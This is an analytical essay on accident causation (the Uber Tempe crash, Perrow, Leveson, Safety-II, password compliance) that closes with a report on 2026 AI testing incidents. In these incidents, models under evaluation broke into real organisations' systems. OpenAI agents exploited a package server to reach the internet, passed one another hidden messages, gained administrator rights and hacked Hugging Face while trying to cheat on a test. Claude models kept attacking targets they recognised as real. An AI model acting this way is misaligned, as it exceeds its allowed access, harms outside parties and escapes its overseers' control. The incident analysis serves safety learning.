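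The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the 39-minute trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone, including one glance that lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her. Looking away may have seemed reasonable to her because she had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and Uber had rewarded her performance a few months earlier. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", a decline in monitoring that tends to get worse as the automation fails less often and is closely related to automation bias. Complacency may explain why she expected the car to drive safely, but it doesn't fully explain why she took out her phone before leaving the garage, even though Uber's rules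 banned using one.

The software had to detect obstacles, predict where they would go and avoid them. It had plenty of feedback from its radar, cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. But each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. So although she was walking steadily across the road, the software kept classing her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It also was not designed to assume that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk meant to cross.

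Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently, and they expected the operator to deal with real emergencies. If braking within the software's limits couldn't prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. The engineers solved both problems after the crash, so although the original decision had a technical reason, it wasn't forced on them.

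Uber was responsible for testing the software safely and for keeping operators attentive. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Those reviews still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

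Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017. It then gave operators a tablet that made it easier to record events, and moved to one person so that it could run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two, according to Fortune (2019). Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. This record may have made the change look safe, but it did not measure how often operators looked away when the road was clear. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also served as safety manager.

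Arizona regulated drivers and the use of its roads. A 2015 order by the governor let companies test automated cars as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Companies didn't have to apply, so the state never got to review or reject a plan for keeping operators attentive. Seventeen days before the crash, a new order required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside. Uber didn't have to submit one because its car had an operator. With a licensed driver present, officials could probably treat the car much like any other. Federal guidance also encouraged states to remove obstacles to automated vehicles, and federal safety reports from developers were voluntary.

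The next step in Leveson's method is to look across these levels. The engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and Uber's managers relied on the same operator when they removed the second person. The state required less of Uber because the operator was there. Several apparent safeguards depended on one person's attention, which nobody was checking. The dependence is stronger than in the example of the three rushed checkers, because here the designers of one safeguard had weakened it, assuming another would work.

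Uber's trainers and operators also knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, but Uber had not made this knowledge a requirement for the software. The company used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for such people, and operators told investigators that they met them routinely. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

The NTSB, which Congress requires to determine a probable cause, named the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Leveson's method would produce much the same list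 without ranking it. The ranking made little difference to the remedies. The NTSB issued six recommendations to the federal road-safety agency, the state of Arizona, an association of state motor-vehicle administrators, and Uber, but did not recommend that operators be more careful.

The evidence for these causes varies in strength. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed ideal sensors, but in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, emergency braking also avoided a dummy or greatly reduced the speed of impact. The evidence that an attentive operator could have prevented the crash is about as strong. No comparable test exists for a second operator, a better safety culture or a state application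 process, although each could plausibly have helped.

### Security breaches and AI

Ebert and colleagues argue that the kind of explanation people look for largely determines what they find, and therefore what they fix. After a phishing attack, an investigator who expects a single cause finds the employee who clicked. One who thinks in chains of events also identifies the missing filter, and one interested in culture asks staff whether they feel able to report mistakes. An investigator using Leveson's approach would study whether employees' reports reach the security team and change what it does.

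Ebert and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the 2019 data breach at the American bank Capital One. The simple explanation was a misconfigured firewall, but researchers who applied control theory to the public record traced the breach to flaws in management across the organisation. Their account is more complete, though they had the benefit of hindsight.

*Unsafe at any AUC* makes this argument most fully for AI. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on carmakers who blamed crashes on drivers. AUC, the area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model separates two classes of cases. Kroll and colleagues argue that developers treat good scores as evidence of safety, when safety depends on how people and organisations use the model. In one example, a model chose patients for extra medical care by predicting what their care would cost. Black patients in the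 United States incur lower costs than others with the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict cost.

Kroll and colleagues list six conditions that recur in disasters and that they also see in AI companies. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down to operators and users. Kroll and colleagues use these conditions to dispute the common belief that disasters are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions. They argue that the hazards were usually well known, but social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting on them. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, an internal stress test showed that the bank's bonds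 were vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and collapsed about two and a half years later.

This is in tension with Perrow, whom they cite with approval, because he stressed interactions that nobody had anticipated. The two views are easier to reconcile if we separate the hazard from the exact sequence of events. Probably nobody at Uber foresaw the particular run of changing classifications that preceded Herzberg's death, but everybody there knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks. Knowing the hazard would have been enough, because a car that brakes hard for anything in its path doesn't need to identify it correctly.

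The claim about known hazards may still reflect hindsight bias, because Kroll and colleagues picked prominent disasters and didn't count warnings that weren't followed by one. The argument is strongest where a warning was specific and easy to act on, or where the company had already accepted it for other purposes, as Uber had when it trained its operators.

Attempts to include the whole system in risk calculations are at an early stage. The usual formula combines possible accidents, their likelihood and their consequences. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) searched standards and research on AI risk and found no version with an explicit term for how well people, technology and organisation fit together. They propose adding a factor of up to 2, where values below 1 reduce the risk and values above 1 increase it. Their example is a ship-fuelling station where AI warns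 staff that escaping hydrogen may soon reach a flammable concentration. Adding software to monitor the AI would lower the risk in the usual formula even if nobody had trained the staff to respond to it, whereas the proposed factor would account for the missing training.

The proposal identifies a real gap, but its factor has no agreed scale, and its proposers haven't measured it at a working station. The limit of 2 also looks too low if the factor works as an ordinary multiplier. In the example of the three checkers, a shared rush made the danger eleven times greater without changing anyone's average performance.

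Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) argue in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that detailed explanations of an AI system's output, which are meant to help people judge it, can overload readers, who then accept the output with less thought. Their model of how such risks contribute to one another has not been tested.

### Objections and replies

Critics of Perrow complain that nobody can measure his two properties, complexity and coupling, so after an accident it is easy to decide that the system had plenty of both. The Tempe crash is hard to classify because the software's handling of Herzberg was complicated and the final emergency lasted 1.2 seconds, but a person crossing a lit road is about as simple a hazard as drivers meet. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations add that some complex, tightly coupled operations, such as aircraft carriers, have run for long periods with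 few serious accidents.

Perrow's defenders can reply that his terms still help in comparing designs. An investigator can measure how long people have between a wrong action and irreversible harm, and count how many of them could prevent the harm in that time. By that measure, an AI agent that deletes emails while its owner runs to her computer is more tightly coupled than one that has to wait for her answer. This reply supports Perrow's advice to build in slack, but not his claim that accidents in certain systems are inevitable, which would need a way to identify those systems in advance.

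A more general complaint is that looking at the whole system turns everything into a cause. The NTSB traced the Tempe crash as far as state and federal policy, but it could have gone on to competition among carmakers or the reasons Herzberg had no home. Even the landscaping played a part, because a brick pattern on the median looked like a footpath leading to where she crossed, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. A company that receives a list of 30 causes may still not know which to fix first.

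Leveson's method is a partial answer, because it includes only controllers that had some responsibility for the constraint and some power to enforce it. This excludes the general state of the car industry but includes the governor's order. The method doesn't rank the remaining factors. To do that, an organisation needs evidence like Volvo's about how much a particular change would have altered the outcome and what it would have cost. Investigators rarely have such evidence about culture, so they can easily blame "poor safety culture" without being able to test that conclusion well.

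The strongest moral objection to the systems view is that it spreads responsibility so widely that nobody has any. Lawyers and philosophers call this the problem of many hands. An operator who watches television instead of the road has done something wrong, and a long account of organisational pressures can obscure that. It can also protect executives, since a company can express regret about its culture without anyone resigning.

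Kroll and colleagues are more worried that operators will be blamed for failures of the whole system. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compared operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator with negligent homicide, and Kroll and colleagues think she took blame that belonged to a larger system. The same could happen to a nurse whose employer makes her responsible for catching a medical chatbot's bad advice.

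The comparison suits the nurse better than the Tempe operator. The nurse may be doing her best without the information she needs to judge the advice, whereas the operator had a clear view of the road and was breaking a rule. But the operator's responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's. A court can hold her responsible for looking away while a regulator holds the company responsible for never checking. Kroll and colleagues themselves praise organisations that spread safety duties widely but say clearly who is accountable for each decision. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimed if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The system also sent a report to the operator's supervisor, who had to review the video and decide how to respond.

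## The case that people keep systems safe

Investigators of the Tempe crash asked what went wrong on a single trip by an Uber test car. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, would also ask about the thousands of uneventful trips before it. They would want to know, for example, how often an operator had braked for somebody the software had misjudged. An organisation that studies only its accidents learns how its staff cause them without learning how they prevent others, and its remedies may make it harder for staff to keep doing so.

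### Cook's broken systems

Richard Cook, a physician at the University of Chicago, set out much of this view in his 1998 treatise *How Complex Systems Fail*, which makes 18 short points. Like Reason, he held that a catastrophe requires several small failures at once. But he thought nobody could remove every small failure from a hospital or a power grid, because that would cost too much and few of them look dangerous beforehand. Such systems therefore always run partly broken. They keep going because they have backups and because people work around the faults.

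Cook listed some of the things these people do. They move vulnerable parts of the system out of harm's way, put scarce resources where they expect demand, keep a way to retreat if a plan fails, and watch for early signs of trouble so they can cut back in time. Most of this looks like ordinary work, so outsiders rarely notice it.

Operators also have to produce output while they keep the system safe. Managers tend to stress output in quiet times and safety after an accident, and they often don't make clear how much risk is acceptable for how much output. Operators settle this with each decision. Cook called all such decisions gambles, even those that turn out well, as when a nurse leaves one patient early to reach a sicker one and both recover.

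Cook offered no data, and his claim that every catastrophe takes several failures would be hard to disprove. His claim that operators continually prevent accidents is easier to test, because researchers can watch people at work and count the faults they catch.

### Work as planned and work as done

*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper on health care, turns Cook's observation into a different definition of safety. Safety-I aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, while Safety-II aims for as many as possible to go right. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator studies the failure, and a Safety-II investigator also studies how people managed the other 9,999.

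The definitions rest on different ideas about causes. In Safety-I, work succeeds when everyone follows the plan and fails when some part breaks or someone departs from the plan. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that success and failure both come from the same everyday adjustments. People never have quite the time, staff or information they need to follow the plan exactly, so they make approximate adjustments. These are usually good enough, but occasionally several of them combine to cause a failure.

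This creates a gap between work as planned, which Hollnagel calls "work-as-imagined", and work as done. The white paper mentions guidelines of 50 pages or more for common complaints such as headache and asthma. An emergency doctor who read and applied every page for each patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force. Trade unions have long exploited the gap by "working to rule", in which staff disrupt an employer by following every instruction exactly.

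A departure from procedure can therefore keep a ward open. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* (Zimmermann, Schöni and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker that the departures behind a few incidents in health care had almost always contributed to successful treatment as well. This means an investigator can't judge the departures from incident files alone, although it doesn't show that they were safe.

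Suppose a hospital has 50 incidents in 10,000 shifts, and staff had skipped a certain check in 40 of the 50. Investigators would also need to know how often staff skip the check on shifts without incidents to tell whether skipping it is as dangerous as it looks.

| | If staff skip the check in half of all shifts | If staff skip it in 95% of shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts without the check | 5,000 | 9,500 |
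| Incidents in those shifts | 40 (0.8%) | 40 (0.4%) |
| Shifts with the check | 5,000 | 500 |
| Incidents in those shifts | 10 (0.2%) | 10 (2%) |

In the left-hand numbers, incidents are four times as common when staff skip the check, but in the right-hand numbers they are about five times as common when staff do it. The check may take nurses away from patients who need them, or staff may do it only on the most difficult shifts. To find out, the hospital would have to observe ordinary work, which incident files don't cover.

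### Four abilities, and a margin for surprises

Hollnagel breaks resilience down into four abilities, which a ward that depends on electronic patient records can illustrate.

- **Respond.** When the records system stops working, the nurses switch to paper charts and agree who will carry test results from the laboratory.
- **Monitor.** A nurse notices that results have been reaching the screen a little later each day and reports it before the system stops altogether.
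- **Learn.** The ward reviews the breakdown, and also asks how the night shift got through a similar slowdown the month before without anyone hearing about it.
- **Anticipate.** Before a software upgrade, the manager prints the medication lists and brings in an extra nurse, although nothing has gone wrong.

A ward can be good at coping with breakdowns and poor at reporting problems. Staff who cope well with every breakdown may never report the slow results, and then managers have no reason to replace the system.

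David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, has concentrated on events that nobody prepared for. He uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch beyond the range of trouble it normally handles well. The opposite is brittleness, in which a system performs well up to its limit and then collapses. For example, suppose a help desk can deal with 50 requests an hour and usually gets 45. If an attack raises the number to 70, the queue grows by 20 an hour, and after five hours 100 people are waiting. The desk can stretch by borrowing colleagues from another department, but only if they have already learned tasks such as resetting a password.

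Spare capacity of this kind looks like waste on an ordinary day, and Woods warns that organisations tend to use any slack they gain to do more work at a faster pace. The margin for surprises then disappears, which resembles Rasmussen's drift towards the boundary.

The response to a 2019 cyber-attack on a German university shows what stretching can involve. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, employees improvised, people from other universities helped assess the damage and restore systems, and staff gave out new passwords for all 38,000 affected accounts by hand. Zimmermann and colleagues credit these efforts, together with good emergency management, with limiting the damage. But this is a single success, and they don't compare it with a university that had fewer helpers or a stricter plan.

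### What password users told Adams and Sasse

Adams and Sasse had already made a similar argument about computer security in *Users are not the enemy* (1999). They collected 139 answers to an online questionnaire, about half of them from employees of one technology company. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm about how they chose, remembered and shared passwords.

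Half of those who answered the questionnaire wrote their passwords down in some form, and half used linked passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3 in turn. Several blamed the password rules. One employee wrote the password down because the company demanded a new one every month, and another said constant changes led people to choose passwords that a cracking program could break in seconds. Linked passwords were also harder to remember, because people confused one with the next.

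Other rules clashed with the way people worked. The technology company issued individual passwords for work that teams did together, but its staff wanted shared ones. The company hoped that individual passwords would let it trace who had done what. The one user who had thought about tracing cheerfully admitted to using colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that the colleagues would get the blame. At the construction firm, departments shared passwords even for personal material such as email, and the staff wanted their own.

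Users also knew little about the threat, partly because security departments thought it safer to tell them as little as possible. One employee thought a wife's maiden name was a good password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. A manager who had never seen any hacking did not consider it a problem. By contrast, at the construction firm, where security was poor and the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords.

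Adams and Sasse concluded that security departments and users were making each other worse. Departments assumed that users were careless and imposed stricter rules, users found the rules unworkable and evaded them, and the evasions confirmed the departments' opinion. The technology company responded by running a cracking program on its staff's passwords and advising anyone whose password was broken. The company also decided to give people with many passwords a single login.

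The study relied on self-reports and did not measure whether the evasions led to break-ins. It is good evidence that the rules changed behaviour in ways their designers had not intended, but weaker evidence of how much security the companies lost.

### The compliance budget

In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) took the next step by asking how much inconvenience people will accept. They interviewed 17 employees of two companies about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the organisation, and comply only up to a point. Beautement and colleagues compare this limit to a financial budget, which an organisation can spend on the precautions that matter most or waste on ones that achieve little.

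*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides that draws on this work, includes mental effort, delays, and the trouble of restarting a task after an interruption in the burden of security rules, along with time. It gives more weight to the burden users perceive than to the burden a manager could measure, and it adds up the burden across all of a person's tasks. A security team that assesses each new rule separately may find every one reasonable and still exceed the budget. Some of the damage is indirect, as when employees stop taking a company laptop home or avoid working with outside partners.

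Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest that such a limit exists, but not to show where it is. *Comply or die is dead* supports the general idea with a larger set of interviews. It analyzed 126 employees' reasons for breaking policy, and conflict between security and productive work was again a central theme. The limit presumably also varies between people, and an employee who has just seen a colleague's account stolen may tolerate far more than usual.

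### People as the solution

Zimmermann and Renaud (2019), in *Moving from a “Human-as-Problem” to a “Human-as-Solution” Cybersecurity Mindset*, brought these ideas together with the safety research. They examined how governments, industry and hackers describe the security problem, and found that people in various roles generally appeared as the problem. Their alternative, "Cybersecurity, Differently", assumes that everyone in the organisation means well, and it looks for whatever helps them produce good outcomes. They illustrated the proposal with a fictional organisation, which can't show that it works.

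Zimmermann and colleagues make the case more moderately in a 2024 article in *Communications of the ACM*. They divide security measures into three kinds. Constraining measures, such as automatic filters or bans on USB sticks, limit what people can do. Considering measures, such as memorable passphrases, make security easier to use. Enabling measures help people contribute to security themselves. They recommend adding enabling measures to the other two kinds, and accept that some constraints are necessary.

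Its main example is a fraudulent email that gets through the filters. A company would normally investigate why some employees clicked. Zimmermann and colleagues would also compare the employees who reported the email with those who didn't. Those who reported it may have learned something from a course, heard a warning from a colleague, or known whom to tell. If most people who stayed silent had recognised the fraud but couldn't find the reporting address, another lesson on recognising fraud would waste time.

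Research has paid little attention to such contributions. *Human-Centered Cybersecurity Revisited* cites a review of 49 studies of security behaviour, of which 36 concentrated on compliance and only 10 also considered voluntary efforts beyond the rules. The article leaves open how a company should measure success other than by counting errors, and how it should deal with malicious insiders. Such insiders are a problem for any approach that assumes good intentions, though limits on access protect against both dishonest and deceived employees.

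### A password rule that costs five minutes a day

Suppose a company with 200 employees locks every screen after three idle minutes. Staff must type a 16-character password to get back in and choose a new one every 30 days. If each employee types it 15 times a day and takes 20 seconds each time, including mistakes, the rule takes five minutes of each employee's day. Across the company, that is nearly 17 hours a day, or the work of about two full-time employees.

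Suppose also that each employee will put up with six minutes of security work a day and already spends three on other precautions, such as calling to confirm unusual payment requests. The new rule brings the total to eight, so each employee chooses which two minutes of work to skip. Some tape the password under the keyboard and change only its last digit each month. Others buy a device that moves the mouse so the screen never locks.

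| | Staff as the problem | Staff as part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for the taped password | Carelessness | The rule costs more than people will pay |
| Likely changes | Block the gadgets, reject passwords that resemble the last one, inspect desks, discipline repeat offenders | Drop the monthly change, lengthen the delay in offices closed to visitors, let people unlock screens with a fingerprint |
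| Measure of success | Fewer violations | Less time lost, more reports of problems and suspicious messages |
| Main danger | Staff save time on a precaution that nobody checks | Staff talk managers out of a rule that was doing some good |

Stricter enforcement may well get the tape off the keyboards, but the total would still be eight minutes, so employees who can no longer evade the password rule may stop making the telephone calls. The violation count would then fall while the company became easier to defraud. If fingerprints and a longer delay cut the time the password rule takes to one minute, the total would fall to four minutes, leaving employees time for the calls.

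Managers who ask why people evade the monthly password change also have a reason to check what it achieves. The change helps if it falls between the theft of a password and its use. If thieves use passwords within a day of stealing them, that happens in about one theft in 30. Even then, a thief who knows that the old password ended in 7 can try the same password with an 8 at the end.

Despite the staff's complaints, the lock may be worth the inconvenience in an office open to visitors, where anyone could sit down at an unlocked computer. Employees who think a maiden name makes a safe password know how much a rule inconveniences them, but they are poor judges of what it prevents. Someone who holds the weakest-link view could also recommend fingerprints, because they give staff fewer chances to reveal a password. The two mindsets differ more over the telephone calls, since only a manager who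 studies how people do their work is likely to find out that the calls have stopped.

### Leveson's critique of Hollnagel

Leveson, who edited an early book on resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods, is the sharpest critic of Safety-II. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) says that Safety-I describes something no industry has practised. Engineers have tried to anticipate hazards for at least a century, and hospitals sterilise their instruments before an infection occurs. Engineers keep people in complex systems because people can deal with the unexpected. For example, she says, America's aviation regulator is resisting, on safety grounds, airlines' wish for single-pilot cockpits.

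Hollnagel and his co-authors present Safety-I and Safety-II as complementary. They accept that most adverse events are simple enough for the older methods and that many existing practices should continue. This answers the charge that they want to abandon prevention, but not the charge that they misdescribe the past. A comment in a health policy journal, *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)* (2018), adds that hospitals often carry out Safety-I badly, which is a poor reason to dismiss it.

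Leveson is persuasive about engineering, but she concedes part of Hollnagel's description of Safety-I. She says that in standard safety engineering, investigators trace a chain of failures back to a root cause, which is close to what Hollnagel says they do. She also acknowledges that operators have been convenient scapegoats for mistakes by designers and managers. Hollnagel's description fits the weakest-link view in computer security, whether or not it is accurate about aviation.

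She also objects that "things going right" is too vague to define safety. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota while polluting the surrounding area, so more can go right and more can go wrong at the same time. The white paper claims that counting successes makes it easier to demonstrate improvement, but if a hospital halves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, its success rate rises only from 99.99% to 99.995%. Counting failures shows the change far more clearly. Advocates of Safety-II could also count other good outcomes, such as prompt treatment, but then the measure would no longer separate safety from productivity. Their case is stronger as advice about what to study than as a method of measuring safety.

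### When adaptation teaches the wrong lesson

More seriously, people learn bad habits from harmless shortcuts, which is how Rasmussen's drift proceeds. Leveson gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that staff used hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with a gradual change in how operators worked, led to a massive overdose. The earlier treatments had shown only that the machine was safe under the conditions in which it had been used.

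In another of her cases, a patient came to harm because nobody gave a drug before surgery. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and those patients had been fine, but this operation was new to the hospital and required the drug. Nobody had told the nurse, the usual handover with the doctor didn't cover it, and the electronic record didn't show whose job it was. Everyone thought somebody else had done it. The same thing happened three times before investigators applied Leveson's methods and identified these causes.

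The case supports her warning that past success is a poor guide once conditions change. But it weakens her claim that she can't imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right, since everyone knew that before the accident. Her own explanation depends on knowing what nurses usually did and what a normal handover left out, and the people who introduced the new operation evidently hadn't considered either.

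Resilience researchers accept that adaptation can end in disaster. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that the same adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes. Cook proposed letting operators see where performance begins to deteriorate, so that they learn how close they are to failure. This suits work in which trouble builds up visibly, such as managing a crowded ward, but it suits security less well, because a shared password works perfectly until someone steals it. The manager who had never seen any hacking had drawn the wrong lesson from experience. Staff who face an invisible threat need someone to tell them about attacks and near misses elsewhere, because they learn almost nothing about the danger from their own successful days.

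### When flexibility excuses bad design

Praise for adaptable staff can also be convenient for the system's designers. A hospital that counts on its nurses to cope with poor software can put off replacing it. According to *safe by design* (2020), a blog post that compares the two schools, Leveson considers reliance on human adaptation dangerous in itself and a sign that designers haven't controlled the hazards. Resilience engineers consider it unavoidable because no design is ever complete.

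In *Safety-III*, Leveson agrees that designers can't foresee everything and that operators will have to improvise. But she insists, following Rasmussen, that operators can do so only if the system lets them tell that something has gone wrong, gives them accurate information about it while there is still time, and provides some means of intervening. When the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement of the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the operators lost their instruments and the power they needed to act, and skill could not make up for that loss.

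Her conditions are a useful test of any claim that a person will keep an automated system safe. Summer Yue could see the AI agent deleting her email but couldn't stop it from her phone. A stop button on the phone would have helped her in a way that advice to be more adaptable could not.

Leveson also argues that nurses, doctors and technicians can't be responsible for foreseeing every hazard and making the whole system resilient. That takes specialists with the time and tools, working with the staff who know the job. Otherwise, an organisation that credits its employees with creating safety can easily end up blaming them when safety is missing, just as it would if it saw them as the weakest link.

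## Person, organisation or model: what caused the AI testing incidents of 2026

AI developers test how well a new model can hack before they release it. They switch off the filters that normally block hacking, to see what the model can do without them, and rely on a sealed network to keep the model away from real computers. In July 2026 two developers disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced one incident on 21 July, and Anthropic announced three on 30 July. Both companies have since published long accounts, and Anthropic has revised its own, so we can see how well each explanation held up against new evidence.

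### An open connection that nobody noticed

Irregular, an Israeli security company, built the tests in which Anthropic's incidents occurred. They were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data, the flag. The prompt told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The test machines were in fact online because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding between the two companies.

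Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes several checks that could have exposed the error. The companies could have tested every route to the internet before the runs, watched the logs during them, or read the transcripts and network records more thoroughly afterwards. Neither company noticed the open connection until late July, although the earliest intrusion Anthropic has found dates from January. The first two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

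OpenAI's announcement of an incident prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day after finding suspicious transcripts, and identified three incidents the next day. It notified Irregular on 27 July.

Six of the 141,006 runs had led to an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only a 4% chance of finding any of them. The open connection was much easier to find than the intrusions, since trying to load an outside web page from an affected machine would probably have revealed it. Anthropic and Irregular could therefore have checked for the problem with little effort before the tests, but the only check left afterwards took a lot of work.

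### Four explanations in four months

On 30 July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and equipment around a model, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developers don't want. In its written reasoning, Claude mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise, which seemed understandable given its prompt. Anthropic promised to approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, in keeping with blameless review.

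The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real company and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published one. An unreleased research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat encouraging because the model that stopped was the newest.

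Outside commentators in early August mostly blamed people. The executives quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* attributed the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Most of them work for security companies, which have a commercial interest in that explanation. One of them, Robert Costello of Merlin Group, came closer to the systems view, saying he would expect AI developers to design systems that assume human error.

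Irregular gave its own explanation in August. According to CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, the company used "human oversight" to mean a slip, not supervision, and was referring to one particular mistake. Its staff had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's web domain, although they normally check for this. Four of the six intrusions that Anthropic had found came from that test. Irregular separately described the internet access as unintentional. It also argued that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet.

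Anthropic disclosed another intrusion on 9 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The July search had relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. The intrusion took place in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* explains that the model accidentally gave its target a duplicate network address, which made the task impossible. The model tried and failed eight times to exit, then looked for other ways to finish and broke into a third party's machine. If it had been able to exit, the run might have ended before any harm occurred.

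In the same post, Anthropic withdrew its July reading and reported two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence in front of them, and watched what they did:

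- **Mythos 5** became more likely to mention possible real-world harm when the evidence of a real network was clearer, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **Opus 4.7** attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- **The research model** continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop in July's account may have been luck.

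The research model's result removes much of the encouragement Anthropic had taken from it. The company also admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. Accident investigators have the same problem with people's accounts of themselves, including the Tempe operator's.

In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, again attributed the incidents to human error. Bloomberg reported that he also blamed time pressures at his company, where staff had not set up the controls that should have isolated the tests. He said the models had not subverted any safeguards and that the fix was simple and took less than a day. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all disclosed hacking incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. OpenAI's incident with Irregular was separate from the one it had announced on 21 July, which happened in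 its own test environment.

Lahav's explanation is compatible with Anthropic's September findings, because the network settings explain how the models could reach real systems and the models' faults explain why they attacked them. But it does not fully explain why the settings were wrong. If time pressure contributed, correcting the settings in a day did not remove it, and it could cause a different mistake in the next test. The trouble at four customers could have come from a single faulty template or from a rushed process that produced similar faults several times. Lahav has disclosed too few technical details for outsiders to tell which. Neither company has explained what the "misunderstanding" was. Training the engineer would help if the engineer had forgotten a setting, but not if each company thought the other was responsible for checking it.

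METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed in September to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic promised it an initial eight weeks of access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period in question. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic covered AI's effect on the company's research and was separate from the hacking investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The evidence of biased reasoning and recklessness therefore still comes from Anthropic's own experiments. These experiments deserve some trust because they contradict an earlier conclusion that was more flattering to Anthropic's product.

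### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI tested its models as agents on a network that blocked direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them send requests to the internet. They also used it to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test called ExploitGym.

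The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows how much its staff saw beforehand.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people saw and did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on the package server | No response recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
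| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server | A monitoring tool raised an alarm; responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 5–7 July | | Staff blocked the known routes, removed a shared login and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
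| 8 July | Reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board | No response recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A new alarm led OpenAI to connect its agents with the intrusion |

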